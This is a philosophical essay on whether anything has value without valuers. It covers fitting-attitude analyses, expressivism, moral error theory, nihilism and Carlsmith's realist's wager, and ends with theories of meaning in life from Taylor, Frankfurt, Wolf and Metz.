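One reply is that the happiness is good and the absence of agents adds nothing, so only the happiness has to merit favour. Hurtig (2018), in *The fitting attitudes analysis of value*, reports Bykvist's answer that people also evaluate wider states of affairs, such as outcomes, lives and whole worlds. This is a good answer because asking whether Garden is better than Rock means evaluating worlds, and an analysis of value that did not apply to worlds would be no help.

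Orsi replies that people can take pleasure in something they merely contemplate, as they do when they daydream or read a novel. They can contemplate the egrets' world without believing that it is real or living in it. People can favour one world from another, and in this case they have to. Readers who agree that the egrets' happiness is good are already responding to it in this way from our world.

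Some defenders of the formula say instead that a thing is good if valuing it *would be* fitting were anyone there to do so. This works for the egrets, but Orsi uses an example of Jonathan Dancy's to explain why it can lead us to evaluate the wrong thing. Someone without friends or relatives dies suddenly, far from any possible help, and nobody ever learns of it. If we imagine a witness who grieves, we are no longer evaluating a lonely death. Someone who contemplates the death from another world, however, does not change it.

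Andrew Reisner raised a similar difficulty by imagining something that is good as long as nobody in its world values it and turns bad as soon as somebody does. A village custom that is charming only while nobody prizes it might be a little like this. Orsi's approach can allow that such a thing is good, because valuing it from outside its world doesn't make it bad. But if we ask what would be fitting for people in the same world, their valuing the thing would destroy the value we wanted to explain.

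### How strongly to feel about an imaginary world

The formula has to explain how good things are as well as whether they are good. Bykvist argued that the strength of a fitting feeling is a poor guide to how good or bad something is. It is fitting to be more pleased by your own child's happiness than by another child's equal happiness, but your child's happiness is no better. A recent tragedy that killed a few people may merit more distress than the Punic Wars, which were worse. If 100 people died yesterday, their deaths merit more distress than 101 deaths that could have happened instead, although the 101 would have been worse. This matters for the egrets, because anyone who thinks about their world is thinking about a merely possible one.

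Orsi's solution is to judge value from behind the veil of ignorance in Rawls's original position. A thing is good to degree *n* if it would be fitting to favour it to degree *n* on contemplating it at "zero distance", setting aside who one is, what time it is and which world is actual. Bykvist had already objected to this proposal that nobody could be ignorant in the required way about a world without contemplators, because anyone who thinks about such a world knows that it is not the actual one. Suppose that the egrets there are miserable. If nobody can be at zero distance from their misery, every claim about what would be fitting at zero distance is vacuously true, like a claim about the elephants in an empty room, so the misery counts as good.

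Orsi answers that the veil restricts what people may take into account, even if they know more. A juror who has heard inadmissible evidence cannot forget it, but she can leave it out of her verdict. Likewise, a reader can know that the egrets are imaginary and still judge their misery as if that made no difference.

This avoids the vacuous result, but how to decide which facts to set aside is less clear. The natural reason to ignore the fact that a child is mine is that it does not affect how good the child's happiness is, but an analysis of goodness that appealed to this reason would be circular. Orsi could simply list the facts to ignore, and he admits that the list needs further work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no solution to the problem of partial preferences, such as a preference for saving a friend over a stranger, is yet widely accepted.

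### Truths nobody will ever think of

Hurtig accepts that Orsi's reply may work for imaginary worlds but looks for a problem in the actual world. Hurtig asks us to suppose that there is an important truth that would be good to know, and that nobody in the actual world will ever have any attitude toward it. Such truths very probably exist, though any truth we could cite as an example would not qualify. It seems bad that nobody will ever think of this truth. But nobody in the actual world can regret that fact, because regretting it would mean thinking of the truth.

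Hurtig argues that someone in another possible world could not regret for us that a particular truth goes unnoticed here, because nothing connects that person to our world. They could imagine a world like ours, but nothing would make their thought about ours rather than one of the countless others in which the same truth goes unnoticed. We can regret in general that some important truths will never occur to anyone, but that is different from regretting that a particular truth goes unnoticed.

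A defender might deny that the situation is bad, since ignorance of something is not bad just because knowing it would be good. Hurtig replies that the same problem then arises for neutral value. On the fitting-attitude view, a thing is neutral if indifference to it is fitting, but being indifferent to a thing is different from never having thought of it. The problem also arises for comparisons, because nobody could prefer the situation in which someone had thought of the truth.

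Hurtig's argument relies on the principle that an attitude is fitting only if someone can have it. This is plausible for what people *ought* to do, since it is pointless to demand the impossible, but less plausible for what things merit. A death can merit grief from a man too numb to feel any, and a joke may be funny even if the last person who could have understood it died before hearing it. A defender of the analysis who gives up the principle can say that the unnoticed situation merits regret that nobody is able to feel. But then fittingness no longer guides anyone in such cases, and its power to guide people was one of the attractions of the analysis. Hurtig points out that a hedonist avoids this problem, because if being valuable simply is being pleasurable, a pleasure can be good even if nobody is able to favour it.

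In any case, the argument does not undermine judgements about lifeless worlds, which people can contemplate, or about our own universe before life began. Bykvist's *‘They Smiled at the Good and Frowned at the Bad’* (2023) later reconsidered the analysis, and Orsi's *Happy Egrets Strike Back?* (2023), in the same volume, returned to the egrets.

### Whose attitudes count?

Orsi's distinction between the world in which someone favours a thing and the world that contains the thing also helps people who think that attitudes make value claims true. They can judge an imagined world by the attitudes found in it, or by the attitudes we have as we consider it, which might include valuing canyons wherever they are and condemning cruelty for sport.

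| Imagined world | Attitudes found there | Verdict by those attitudes | Verdict by ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A canyon that nobody ever sees | none | neither good nor bad | good |
| A canyon that all the inhabitants loathe | loathing | bad | good |
| Dog fights that every person there enjoys | approval | good | bad |

Street's remark that nothing was valuable before life began fits the third column. A constructivist could instead use the last column and say that, by our standards, the young Earth had coastlines worth valuing before anything could value them. In the same way, if our wishes count, James can rank Rock above Pit, since we would rather nothing existed than that most lives were full of suffering.

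The method's weakness is that anyone can use it. The people who loathe canyons can judge our world by their own attitudes and call the Grand Canyon bad, and by their standards they will be right. David Lewis, who explained value by what people are disposed to value under ideal conditions, considered fixing value by our actual dispositions in this way. He thought it made the worry about contingency harder to express but did not remove it. He seems to be right. We can no longer say that canyons would be worthless if we had been different, but we can still say that we would then have used "good" for other things and been just as correct.

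Expressivists try to avoid this result by denying that attitudes make value claims true, because they think a person who calls the canyon good is not reporting anyone's attitude. Schwenkenbecher and Rubin describe an expressivist for whom judging something good means accepting norms that require people to value it. The claim that nature would be worthless if nobody cared about it then expresses an odd norm that requires people to value nature only if they already do. Few people who love nature accept that norm. Similarly, someone can condemn hitting children even in societies that approve of it, because the norm she accepts applies to those societies too.

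Simon Blackburn, a leading expressivist, gives the same kind of answer to people who worry that our values have accidental origins. Whether we should take an obligation less seriously because we acquired it by accident is itself a moral question, and we can answer no. Expressivists can even call it a fact that the canyon is good, if calling something a fact adds nothing to asserting it.

### Can expressivists have it both ways?

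Blackburn calls this project quasi-realism, because it aims to justify the way realists talk without accepting their picture of the world. In "Mind-Independence Without the Mystery" (2011), Street argued that quasi-realists cannot hold both of the claims they want to make, that cruelty would be bad even if everyone approved of it and that the world contains nothing beyond what the sciences describe. She asked them the same question she had asked realists in her Darwinian dilemma: if truths about value do not depend on our attitudes, how did evolution happen to give us attitudes that match them?

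Quasi-realists who agree that there is a match to explain face the same problem as realists. If they instead say that there is no match to explain because there are only our attitudes, they seem to have given up the claim that value is independent of us.

Expressivists reply that Street's question makes sense only as a moral question. Asking whether evolution made us good judges of cruelty means asking whether the things it led us to care about are worth caring about, and we can answer that only by using our values. A realist believes there are independent facts about value, and so must explain how our judgments came to match them. The expressivist can explain why we condemn cruelty by pointing to sympathy, upbringing and natural selection, without mentioning such facts.

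The reply partly succeeds. It shows that expressivists can consistently and sincerely call the unseen canyon good without adding anything strange to the universe. But Street's intelligent insects, which care only about their colony, could check their values in the same way and approve of them just as firmly. Expressivists will say that the insects are wrong and can give reasons, such as the suffering the insects ignore, but they cannot point to anything beyond the two sets of attitudes that favours their own. Realists think that such a thing exists, but they still have to answer the Darwinian dilemma.

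## What follows if nothing has value, even where there is life?

Error theorists think that anyone who calls cruelty bad is trying to state a fact that holds whatever people want, but that no such facts exist. Realists share the first claim and expressivists share the second. According to error theorists, life added nothing of value to the universe. Animals brought wants and aversions into it, and people later came to believe that some things really are good. Similarly, many people have believed in witches and accused women of witchcraft, though no witches existed.

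R. M. Hare, a forerunner of today's expressivists, doubted that denying objective values amounts to denying anything. He imagined one world with objective values built into it and another in which those values have been annihilated, while people in both go on caring about the same things. He could see no difference between the two. Mackie replied in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977) that something backs up people's concerns in the first world but not in the second. A man in the first world might also start to care about animals by finding out that their suffering matters, whereas in the second he can only develop a new feeling about them.

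### Mackie's arguments

Mackie's argument from queerness is that objective values would be unlike anything else we know of. Plato, for example, thought that anyone who came to know the Form of the Good would pursue it, whatever their other inclinations. But a person can know an ordinary fact, such as the boiling point of water, and not care. We would also need a special faculty to detect objective values, because our senses and instruments do not register them. Lecture notes from Harvard University (2018) list Mackie's point about how values depend on other facts as a separate argument. People say an act is wrong because it is cruel, but it is hard to say what that "because" refers to in the world.

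Many realists deny that knowing what is good must move anyone. A depressed man may know that his friends are worth seeing and still stay in bed. Jonas Olson, a leading contemporary error theorist, therefore bases the argument on reasons rather than motivation. The rules of chess specify how a bishop moves, but they give someone who does not want to play no reason to follow them. Moral facts, unlike these rules, would have to count for or against an act whatever anyone wanted, and Olson finds this mysterious. Parfit's comparison with mathematics makes objective values seem less strange, but numbers do not give anyone a reason to act.

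The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* treats Mackie's other argument, which starts from moral disagreement, as an argument about which explanation is best. Suppose one society approves of monogamy and another does not. Mackie thought it more likely that people approve of monogamy because they live that way than that one society misperceives a moral fact about marriage. This is plausible about marriage but much less so about pain, which people everywhere think is bad. An error theorist can borrow Street's explanation that evolution would have led us to agree about pain whether or not we were right. Street keeps value by making it depend on our attitudes, but error theorists think she is then talking about something else.

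Mackie was mainly concerned with morality, and *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* argues that he was not a moral nihilist at all, although philosophers usually read him as one. Kahane, in *If Nothing Matters*, sets out an argument about value in general:

1. Nothing matters objectively.
2. For something to matter just is for it to matter objectively.
3. So nothing matters.

Kahane does not endorse the conclusion, but he points out that able philosophers have defended each premise. Few accept both, because realists reject the first and most anti-realists reject the second.

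The strongest reply, named after Moore, is that we are more confident that torturing babies for fun is wrong than we are of any philosophical premise that implies otherwise, so we should reject one of the premises. Olson answers that we would feel this confidence even if nothing were wrong, and offers explanations of how we acquired it. His answer weakens the reply but does not defeat it, because someone who doubts that anything matters objectively can still reject the second premise, a disputed theory about what "matters" means, and go on believing that cruelty is bad.

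### If torture is not wrong, is it permissible?

Error theorists have trouble stating their view. They hold that "torture is impermissible" is false, which seems to imply that torture is permissible. But permissibility is also a moral status, so they have to say that "torture is permissible" is false too. If torture is not permissible, though, it seems to be impermissible. Christine Tiefensee has pressed a version of this problem, and Perl (2022) condenses it into a dilemma in *Formulating moral error theory*. If morality ranks all possible worlds equally, everything is permissible, and if it does not, something is wrong.

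Some error theorists reply that moral claims are neither true nor false, like the claim that the present king of France is bald. Streumer and Wodak (2021), in *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, prefer to call them false. Their example is the claim that Barack Obama has supernatural powers. There are no such powers, and the claim seems simply false.

Their own solution uses the example of a community whose members think that every object is either spiritually pure or spiritually impure. When a visitor denies that a certain house is impure, they conclude that she must think it pure, but she does not believe in spiritual purity at all. Similarly, the step from "not impermissible" to "permissible" assumes that every act has one status or the other, which error theorists reject. "Impermissible" need not mean merely "not permissible", just as "immortal" does not mean merely "not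 mortal", since a stone is neither mortal nor immortal. People hear "torture is not wrong" as approval because speakers normally assume that every act is either permissible or impermissible. An error theorist can correct the impression by adding that torture is not permissible either.

In *Permissibility and Justifying Reasons in the Formal Objection to Moral Error Theory*, Hamer (2026) keeps the assumption and distinguishes two senses of "permissible". People who call killing in self-defence permissible mean that something justifies it, whereas by calling pouring a cup of coffee permissible they mean only that there is no reason against it. "Impermissible" can also have a strong and a weak sense.

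| Status of an act | What it means | Error theorist's verdict on every act |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly impermissible | a moral reason forbids it | false |
| Weakly permissible | no moral reason forbids it | true |
| Strongly permissible | a moral reason justifies it | false |
| Weakly impermissible | no moral reason justifies it | true |

If each strong status is the opposite of a weak one, every act is either strongly impermissible or weakly permissible, and there is no contradiction. Hamer compares weak permissibility to a universe's godlessness, which is not a supernatural property. The solution also shows why error theory doesn't help a torturer. He can truly say that no moral reason forbids what he does, but no moral reason justifies it or forbids others to stop him.

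### Eating, choosing and arguing

Nihilists eat, choose and argue, but this does not show that they think anything is good. Conroy took their eating as a sign that they affirm life, and other critics say much the same about choosing and arguing. However, wanting something, acting to get it and its being good are different things. A man trying to give up smoking may want a cigarette and not reach for one, and if he gives in, he need not think that smoking it was good. Similarly, an error theorist who orders soup wants it and acts to get it, while denying that it is worth having.

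Catherine Wilson imagines a people called the Destroyers of Illusion, who believe that there are only likings and dislikings. They can say that water quenches thirst, meaning that it changes a thirsty person's condition from one he dislikes to one he likes better. They can also hold elections and object to being robbed. But Wilson doubts that all our questions about value are really about liking. If a factory owner keeps his workers at their sewing machines behind barbed wire for twelve hours a day, Wilson already knows that she dislikes this, but she can still investigate whether it is morally acceptable. Error theorists can agree that moral questions are about more than our likings, but they conclude that there are no moral facts for such questions to be about.

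Choosing is a harder case if Korsgaard is right that a rational being cannot decide to pursue an end without taking it to be good. A nihilist who chooses the soup would then hold, at least for a moment, a belief that contradicts her nihilism. Her inconsistency would not make the soup good. Kahane remarks that a person who became convinced that nobody else has a mind might go on treating people as before, and that this would not show he had misunderstood what minds are.

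The charge is most serious when it concerns arguing. Someone who argues for a conclusion seems to offer reasons to believe it, but if there are no reasons of any kind, there is no reason to believe error theory. Bart Streumer, who defends an error theory about all reasons, argues that nobody can believe it. He assumes that anyone who rejects reasons for action on these grounds must also reject reasons for belief, and that nobody can believe something while thinking there is no reason to believe it. The theory could still be true, since an argument can be valid and have true premises even if nobody has a reason to accept its conclusion.

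Kahane doubts both assumptions. Olson has argued that we can explain reasons for belief in ordinary terms, such as evidence that makes a claim likely to be true. Such reasons would still exist if nothing had value. People also seem able to believe in God while admitting that they have no reason to. So a nihilist can argue without refuting herself, although she cannot say that her opponents ought to listen.

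### Would nihilism be a reason to despair?

A young Swiss guest of Hare's read Camus and fell into despair because he thought that nothing mattered. Hare asked him what the word "matters" is for, and suggested that it expresses concern, which is always somebody's concern. The guest admitted that he was concerned about many things, and by Hare's account the crisis passed. If the second premise of Kahane's argument is true, Hare relieved the guest's despair with a mistaken account of what "matters" means.

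Kahane thinks the guest was confused for a different reason. If nothing matters, it does not matter that nothing matters. Despair is normally a response to something bad, and on this view nothing is bad. There would be no reason to go on living, but no reason to stop either. There would also be no reason for the defiance Camus recommended, the irony Thomas Nagel recommended, or carrying on as usual. Mackie wrote that a lack of objective values is "not a good reason for abandoning subjective concern", but if there are no reasons at all, there is no good reason to keep it either.

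Kahane sees little cause for despair if nothing has value, because then nothing ever had any value to lose. But people can feel despair without having a reason for it, and he underestimates disappointment. Someone who has given forty years to a cause because she believed it was truly important wanted something that didn't exist. A frustrated wish can hurt even when nobody judges the frustration to be bad. Neither her misery nor cheerfulness would have any justification.

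### What believing it might do

Kahane thinks that believing in nihilism would be much more dangerous than nihilism itself. Someone who really believed that nothing matters would stop believing that suffering or friendship matters, just as someone who comes to believe that there are no witches stops believing that her neighbour is one. People's concerns also tend to follow their beliefs about value. For example, a keen bird-watcher who comes to see the hobby as pointless will probably stop caring about it. Kahane infers that a true believer in nihilism would lose many of his concerns, including his moral principles and long-term plans. Hunger and the dislike of pain would probably remain, because they do not depend on beliefs about value.

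The loss might go further. Neurologists describe patients with abulia who sit still and silent for very long periods, although they can move and answer questions. When his doctor asked one of them, a former professor, what was on his mind, he said, "I'm just thinking of nothing". Kahane mentions these patients to show that a conscious, intelligent being need not care about anything or do anything. They have severe brain damage, and he does not claim that a philosophical argument would have the same effect.

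Error theorists do not seem to live like this. Kahane answers that most of them reject only moral value, and that people who assert a radical theory may not believe it. The philosopher Carlsmith observes that people who don't believe in objective value can fight as hard as anyone to save their families from a fire, while convinced realists can lose all motivation. He suspects that what people call nihilism often has more to do with depression or disappointment than with metaethics.

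The bird-watching example is also weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who decides that bird-watching is pointless usually has something better to do, but someone who decides that everything is pointless doesn't have that reason to stop. Many concerns may not depend on beliefs about value at all. Parents, for example, probably believe their child is valuable because they love the child, and not usually the other way around. Kahane is probably right that nihilism would weaken some ambitions, especially those that people pursue only because they think them important, but he has not shown that most concerns depend on such beliefs.

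### The wager

If Kahane's prediction is correct, people who wrongly believed in nihilism would stop responding to things that do matter, while people who wrongly rejected it would lose nothing, because nothing would matter. He concludes that we have a practical reason to avoid believing in nihilism, and even to avoid finding out whether it is true. The argument resembles that of the seventeenth-century French philosopher Blaise Pascal, who held that believing in God is prudent because believers gain so much if he exists and lose so little if he does not.

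A simpler wager is about how to act. Suppose you think there is only a 1% chance that anything matters, and you see a child drowning in a shallow pond. You can save her, but doing so will ruin your shoes. Suppose also that if anything matters, her life is worth 100 units, your shoes are worth 1, and walking past counts as 0.

| | Something matters (1%) | Nothing matters (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Save the child | +99 | no value |
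| Walk past | 0 | no value |

If nothing matters, neither act is better, so only the first hypothesis can favour one of them. It favours the rescue by 0.01 × 99 = 0.99 units, and would still favour it if the chance were one in a million. "No value" is not a number, so we cannot calculate a total for either act, but the wager needs only the principle that we can ignore a possibility in which neither act is better.

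Kahane considers a third possibility, that things matter but we are badly wrong about which ones. Perhaps saving the child would be terrible. If we divide the 1% into a 0.6% chance that our values are roughly right and a 0.4% chance that they are exactly reversed, the rescue leads by 0.594 − 0.396 = 0.198 units. Kahane thinks we may assume that our values are more likely to be right than suffering is to be wonderful. That assumption is reasonable, but it is hardest to defend for people who think that only fully independent values could matter, because by Street's argument they could be right about such values only by luck.

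### Betting on realism

Some philosophers doubt that non-naturalist realism is true but act as if it were. They reason that nothing would matter without irreducible truths about value, so only the possibility that such truths exist should affect their choices. Carlsmith calls this the realist's wager and tests it by imagining a deal offered by Martha, an angel who knows the truth about metaethics. She will give you $100 if non-naturalist realism is true, but will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if it is false.

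The wager implies that someone who gives realism a 1% chance and nihilism a 99% chance should accept the deal, because it is worth a dollar on average and the burning happens only if nothing matters. Carlsmith thinks accepting would be horrible.

His first objection is that nobody should be so sure that only non-natural truths could make things matter. Joy, love, pain and grief exist in a purely natural world, and they might matter there. If you give this possibility even a one-in-a-thousand chance, taking the deal causes, on average, more than a tenth of a death that matters, in return for about a dollar.

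Martha also offers a choice between two buttons. The red one saves one life if non-naturalist realism is true, and the blue one saves ten lives if it is false. Carlsmith works out the result for someone who assigns a 10% chance to realism, 1% to a natural world in which things matter, and 89% to nihilism.

| | Realism (10%) | Natural world, things matter (1%) | Nihilism (89%) | Average number of lives saved that matter |
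|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red button | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Blue button | 0 | 10 | 10, but they do not matter | 0.1 |

The buttons are equal. If the blue button saved nine lives instead, the wagerer would have to press the red one, and so prefer a 10% chance of saving one person to a 90% chance of saving nine. Some people feel that lives would matter more if realism were true. If lives would matter ten times as much, the blue button would have to save a hundred people to match the red one. But then it is hard to know where to stop, because lives might matter even more if God commanded us to save them. Carlsmith would press the blue button even if it gave only a 50% chance of saving one life.

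His other objection applies even to someone who is certain that only non-natural truths could make anything matter. In another version of the deal, Martha pays $100 if nihilism is false and burns everyone if it is true. Carlsmith points out that nihilism does not require indifference, because if there are no truths about what we should do, it is not true that we should be indifferent to burning children. Most of us would still desperately want to save them. He imagines a court that hears a representative from each possible world. The nihilist has to stay silent if the judge asks whether anyone can say that we should not take the deal, but will beg us to refuse it if the judge asks whether anyone wants us to. Carlsmith sees no good reason to let the judge ask only about what we should do.

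A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that in a nihilist world, wanting to free a trapped deer is no more a reason to free it than a reason to read *Hamlet*. This is true, so Carlsmith cannot show that a nihilist *ought* to refuse the deal. He only needs to show that she can decide to refuse it, and that people who care about what happens in such a world need not ignore that world.

Another reader, Jake, asked about a gamble that will kill your family if all outcomes are equally good, and otherwise do nothing. Many people would hesitate here too, although in this case there is a truth about value and it implies that the deaths make nothing worse. Carlsmith admits that he might have to accept this gamble. That weakens his second objection, since our reluctance seems much the same in both cases, but it does not affect his first.

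Parfit was the most prominent philosopher to tie what matters so closely to non-naturalism. Schroeder reports in *What Matters about Meta-ethics?* that Parfit thought he would have wasted much of his life if truths about what matters were reducible to other facts. Carlsmith thinks such people frighten themselves unnecessarily, although he grants the wager is better than total despair for anyone who cannot give up the belief.

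Critics of non-naturalism sometimes add that it would make no sense to care about properties that have no effect on anything. Chappell, in *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?*, replies that they misunderstand the part these properties play in the theory. A non-naturalist who pulls a child out of a pond can care about the child, not about a property of mattering, and think that the property makes her concern correct. This is a good defence of non-naturalism, but it does not help the wager, because a rescuer whose concern is for the child would still have that concern if she learned that nothing made it correct.

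## Can people make their own lives meaningful by caring about things?

A nihilist who thinks that nothing has value can still desperately want to save children from a fire. Subjectivists about meaning in life believe that caring about things in this way is enough to make a person's life meaningful, whether or not life as a whole has a purpose. Critics reply that it matters what a person cares about, and some conclude that a meaningful life needs values that do not depend on us.

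### Sisyphus gets what he wants

In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. Richard Taylor's book *Good and Evil* (1970) uses the story to work out what a meaningless life is. Taylor argues that the work is meaningless because nothing comes of it, not because it is hard. Replacing the stone with a pebble would add no meaning. The work would be just as pointless if one gang of prisoners kept digging holes and another kept filling them in. But it would have a point if Sisyphus pushed up many stones that stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful, lasting temple.

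Taylor then imagined that the gods put a substance in Sisyphus's veins that makes him want only to roll stones. He first said that this adds no meaning, because still nothing comes of the work. But he later argued that this Sisyphus has the better kind of meaning, because he can go on doing what he loves, while a Sisyphus who hated the work and cared only about the temple would eventually finish it and have nothing to do but look at it for eternity. Taylor thought that we resemble the Sisyphus who loves rolling stones, and concluded that "the meaning of life is from within us." A family may work for years on a farmhouse that later falls into ruin, but their lives got meaning from building the house rather than from the house itself.

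The comparison is unfair because only the stone-rolling Sisyphus has a desire that never runs out. Suppose a third Sisyphus loves building and, after the temple, builds a hospital and then a bridge. He is never bored, and he has buildings to show for his work. Most people would rather be him than the stone-roller. The story may show that results mean little to someone who takes no interest in the work, but it doesn't show that they add nothing for someone who does.

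### Frankfurt on caring

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. When you care about something, you want to go on wanting it, whereas you would not mind losing the desire to flick away a crumb. Frankfurt holds that things are important to people only because of what those people care about. People can still be ignorant of what is important to them. The ancient Greeks had never heard of vitamins, but vitamins were important to them because they cared about their health.

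He argues for this with a regress. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, that difference is important only if it makes a further important difference, and so on. Frankfurt concludes that the regress can stop only at something a person cares about. But it could also stop at something that is important in itself. A burn matters because it hurts, and a realist will say that the pain matters whether or not it makes any further difference. The regress rules out this answer only if we assume that things matter only because of the difference they make.

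Frankfurt considers love the most important kind of caring. In an earlier lecture, *Some Mysteries of Love*, Frankfurt (2000) said that his children were precious to him because he loved them, and that his love did not come from noticing how valuable they were. He thought that people value their own lives in the same way. We cling to life because natural selection has presumably made us love living, not because we have judged our lives to be worth something. Conroy and Rand tried to show that life is good by arguing from what makes value possible, but on Frankfurt's account life is important to us without such an argument.

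Frankfurt also held that loving something, whatever it is, makes a person's life better, other things being equal. If we did everything only for the sake of something else, none of it would have a real point, and we would be terribly bored. He took boredom seriously because it dulls attention and, at the extreme, ends conscious experience.

*The Moral. The Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002) objects that caring can blind people to what is really important to them. Suppose a man becomes so absorbed in a lawsuit against his neighbour that he neglects his wife. Frankfurt can explain the mistake if the man still loves her, because we don't control what we love and can lose sight of it. If the man has stopped loving her, it is harder for Frankfurt to explain what he is missing.

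### Grass, goldfish and cruelty

John Rawls imagined a talented mathematician whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, adds a man who lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand and a woman whose life centers on her goldfish. Evers (2017), in *Meaning in Life and the Metaphysics of Value*, quotes many more examples collected by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, including keeping exactly 3,732 hairs on one's head, re-counting the tiles on the bathroom floor, and harming other people. If caring is enough, lives devoted to these things could be highly meaningful.

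Subjectivists can reasonably reply to the objection about cruelty that a meaningful life need not be a morally good one. A tyrant's life might be full of meaning and still be a life that nobody should lead. According to Philip Quinn's review of Frankfurt's *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt accepted something close to this. On this view, a person can love terrible things wholeheartedly and still have a meaningful life, because having settled ends gives it meaning. Many people separate meaning from morality to some extent, since they call Van Gogh's life meaningful without first asking how he treated others.

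This reply does not help with the grass counter, who harms nobody. Subjectivists can say that few people are like him, because human nature limits what we care about. Frankfurt points out that we cannot help caring about staying alive, being healthy and having some contact with other people. He discusses David Hume's example of someone who would rather have the whole world destroyed than his finger scratched. Such a person makes no logical error, but Frankfurt calls him irrational because the rest of us could not bring ourselves to make that choice. This may explain why we find some pursuits crazy. But the grass counter is only unusual, and if he cares about counting as much as a nurse cares about her patients, subjectivists seem to have to call his life as meaningful as hers.

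They could accept this. Frankfurt doubted that calling something "unworthy" of love has a clear meaning, and suggested that people may mean that loving it requires giving up too much or is demeaning. The counter is also surely better off than he would be if he cared about nothing, but a life can be better than an empty one without being very meaningful.

### Wolf's hybrid view

Wolf agrees with the subjectivists that a person's life is not meaningful if she is bored by everything she does. But she thinks that the things a person cares about must also be worth caring about. In her words, "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". The person also has to engage actively with what she loves, for instance by creating or protecting it, and not just admire it from a distance.

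Doing something worthwhile is not enough either. Wolf imagines that Sisyphus's stone scares away vultures that would otherwise spread disease in a nearby community. If he neither knows nor cares about this, it is hard to see how it makes his life more meaningful. An assembly-line worker may know that his work is valuable and still reasonably feel that something is missing.

Wolf gives two reasons why the worth of a project should matter to a person who already finds it fulfilling. People can look at their lives from outside and want to find something good there, and they do not want to be alone. An artist whom everyone scorns may take comfort in thinking that her work is good and that others could come to appreciate it. Only a life with some real worth can satisfy these wishes. Believing that your life has worth is not enough, just as believing that you have friends does not give you any.

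Wolf also thinks that finding something fulfilling involves seeing it as good. She infers that the contented Sisyphus is either deluded about stone-rolling or no longer intelligent enough to notice how futile it is. This is doubtful, because people can love things they do not think are worth much. A man may be devoted to a hopeless football team and cheerfully admit that it makes no difference whether they win. Sisyphus might love stone-rolling in the same way, without being mistaken about its worth, though his life could still lack something.

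Wolf requires a project's worth to be independent of the person in two ways. First, its value must not lie only in benefiting her. Eating fine chocolates is good only for the eater, so it does not make her life meaningful, but nursing a sick partner may. Second, her own opinion must not settle whether the project is worthwhile. A young lawyer may wrongly see his defence of an unscrupulous company as noble, while Tolstoy went through a period when he could not see the value of his own books.

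Wolf does not claim to know what determines whether something is valuable. She argues that a community's agreement cannot determine this, because if one person can be wrong, so can five thousand. The judgement of an ideally sensitive and well-informed person seems more promising, but we would still want to know whether that person's approval makes things valuable or only detects their value. She calls the matter "an unsolved problem in philosophy". Her view of meaning does not require non-natural properties, or values that are independent of the needs and capacities of conscious beings. Someone could therefore accept her view and still think that nothing in a lifeless world would be good.

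The goldfish example raises a further difficulty, because the fish's comfort is probably worth something whatever its owner thinks. Wolf replies that it is not worth so much of the owner's time and energy, especially when the owner could be doing many other things. If so, how much meaning a project gives someone may depend on their alternatives. Looking after a spider might add more meaning to the life of a prisoner in solitary confinement than to the life of someone with a family and a garden.

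### Metz's objectivist view

As Evers summarises Metz's account, people give their lives meaning by orienting their reason towards fundamental conditions of human existence. Roughly, a condition is fundamental if it accounts for a great deal else. Darwin's work fits well because natural selection explains so much about living things, unlike the number of blades of grass in a park, which explains almost nothing. Metz does not make caring a condition of meaning, so Darwin's life would still have had a good deal of meaning if he had found the work miserable.

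Metz also requires that what is morally and aesthetically valuable be the same for all human beings. Otherwise, he thinks, whether a life is meaningful would depend on whatever people happened to like. But he does not require God or non-natural values, because he is surer that some lives have been meaningful than that such things exist. If he knew both that some lives were meaningful and that meaning required non-natural values, he could deduce that non-natural values exist, but he does not claim to know that they do. So he proposes that words like "beautiful" refer to the natural properties people picked out when they began to use the words.

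Evers objects that this theory is less certain than the claim that some lives have been meaningful. This is a good objection, because if uncertainty about non-natural values is a reason not to make meaning depend on them, the same reasoning applies to Metz's naturalism, which is also uncertain.

### One grass counter, four views

Suppose a man called Walter spends his life counting blades of grass. In one version, he loves counting but discovers nothing. In another, he has a compulsion to count that he would gladly lose. In a third, counting bores him, but he uses the results to work out a basic law of plant growth. The table shows what each view implies about whether his life is meaningful.

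| View | Loves counting, discovers nothing | Counts from a compulsion he hates | Is bored, but discovers a law | What meaning needs beyond Walter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | yes | unclear | only in a sense not worth wanting | a chance to do what he wants |
| Frankfurt | yes | no | no | something to care about, whatever its worth |
| Wolf | no | no | little or none | something worth caring about, by a standard that is not just his own |
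| Metz | no | no | yes | fundamental conditions to engage with, and values that are the same for all human beings |

Taylor's view of the compulsion is unclear because he called Sisyphus's desire compulsive but also said that Sisyphus embraced it. If Walter loved counting and also discovered the law, all four philosophers could call his life meaningful.

Wolf and Metz disagree about the bored discoverer, perhaps partly because people ask about meaning for different purposes. Wolf notes that people who complain that their own lives lack meaning usually feel unfulfilled, but that when we call other people's lives meaningful, we are usually thinking of what they achieved. Her view is more plausible as an account of what we want for ourselves, and Metz's as an account of what we admire in others.

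### Does a meaningful life need realist value?

The grass counter can seem to support realism about value:

1. Walter's life is not meaningful, however much he loves counting.
2. So caring is not enough, and what a person cares about must be worthwhile.
3. So some things are worthwhile whatever anyone's attitudes to them are.

Evers argues that the third claim does not follow. The example suggests that the worth of counting grass does not depend on Walter's attitude, but that worth could still depend on somebody else's. When we call his life trivial, we may be applying a standard based on what we care about, such as understanding, skill and helping people. We can apply this standard to Walter even though he does not share it, and we need not stop when we learn that it comes from us.

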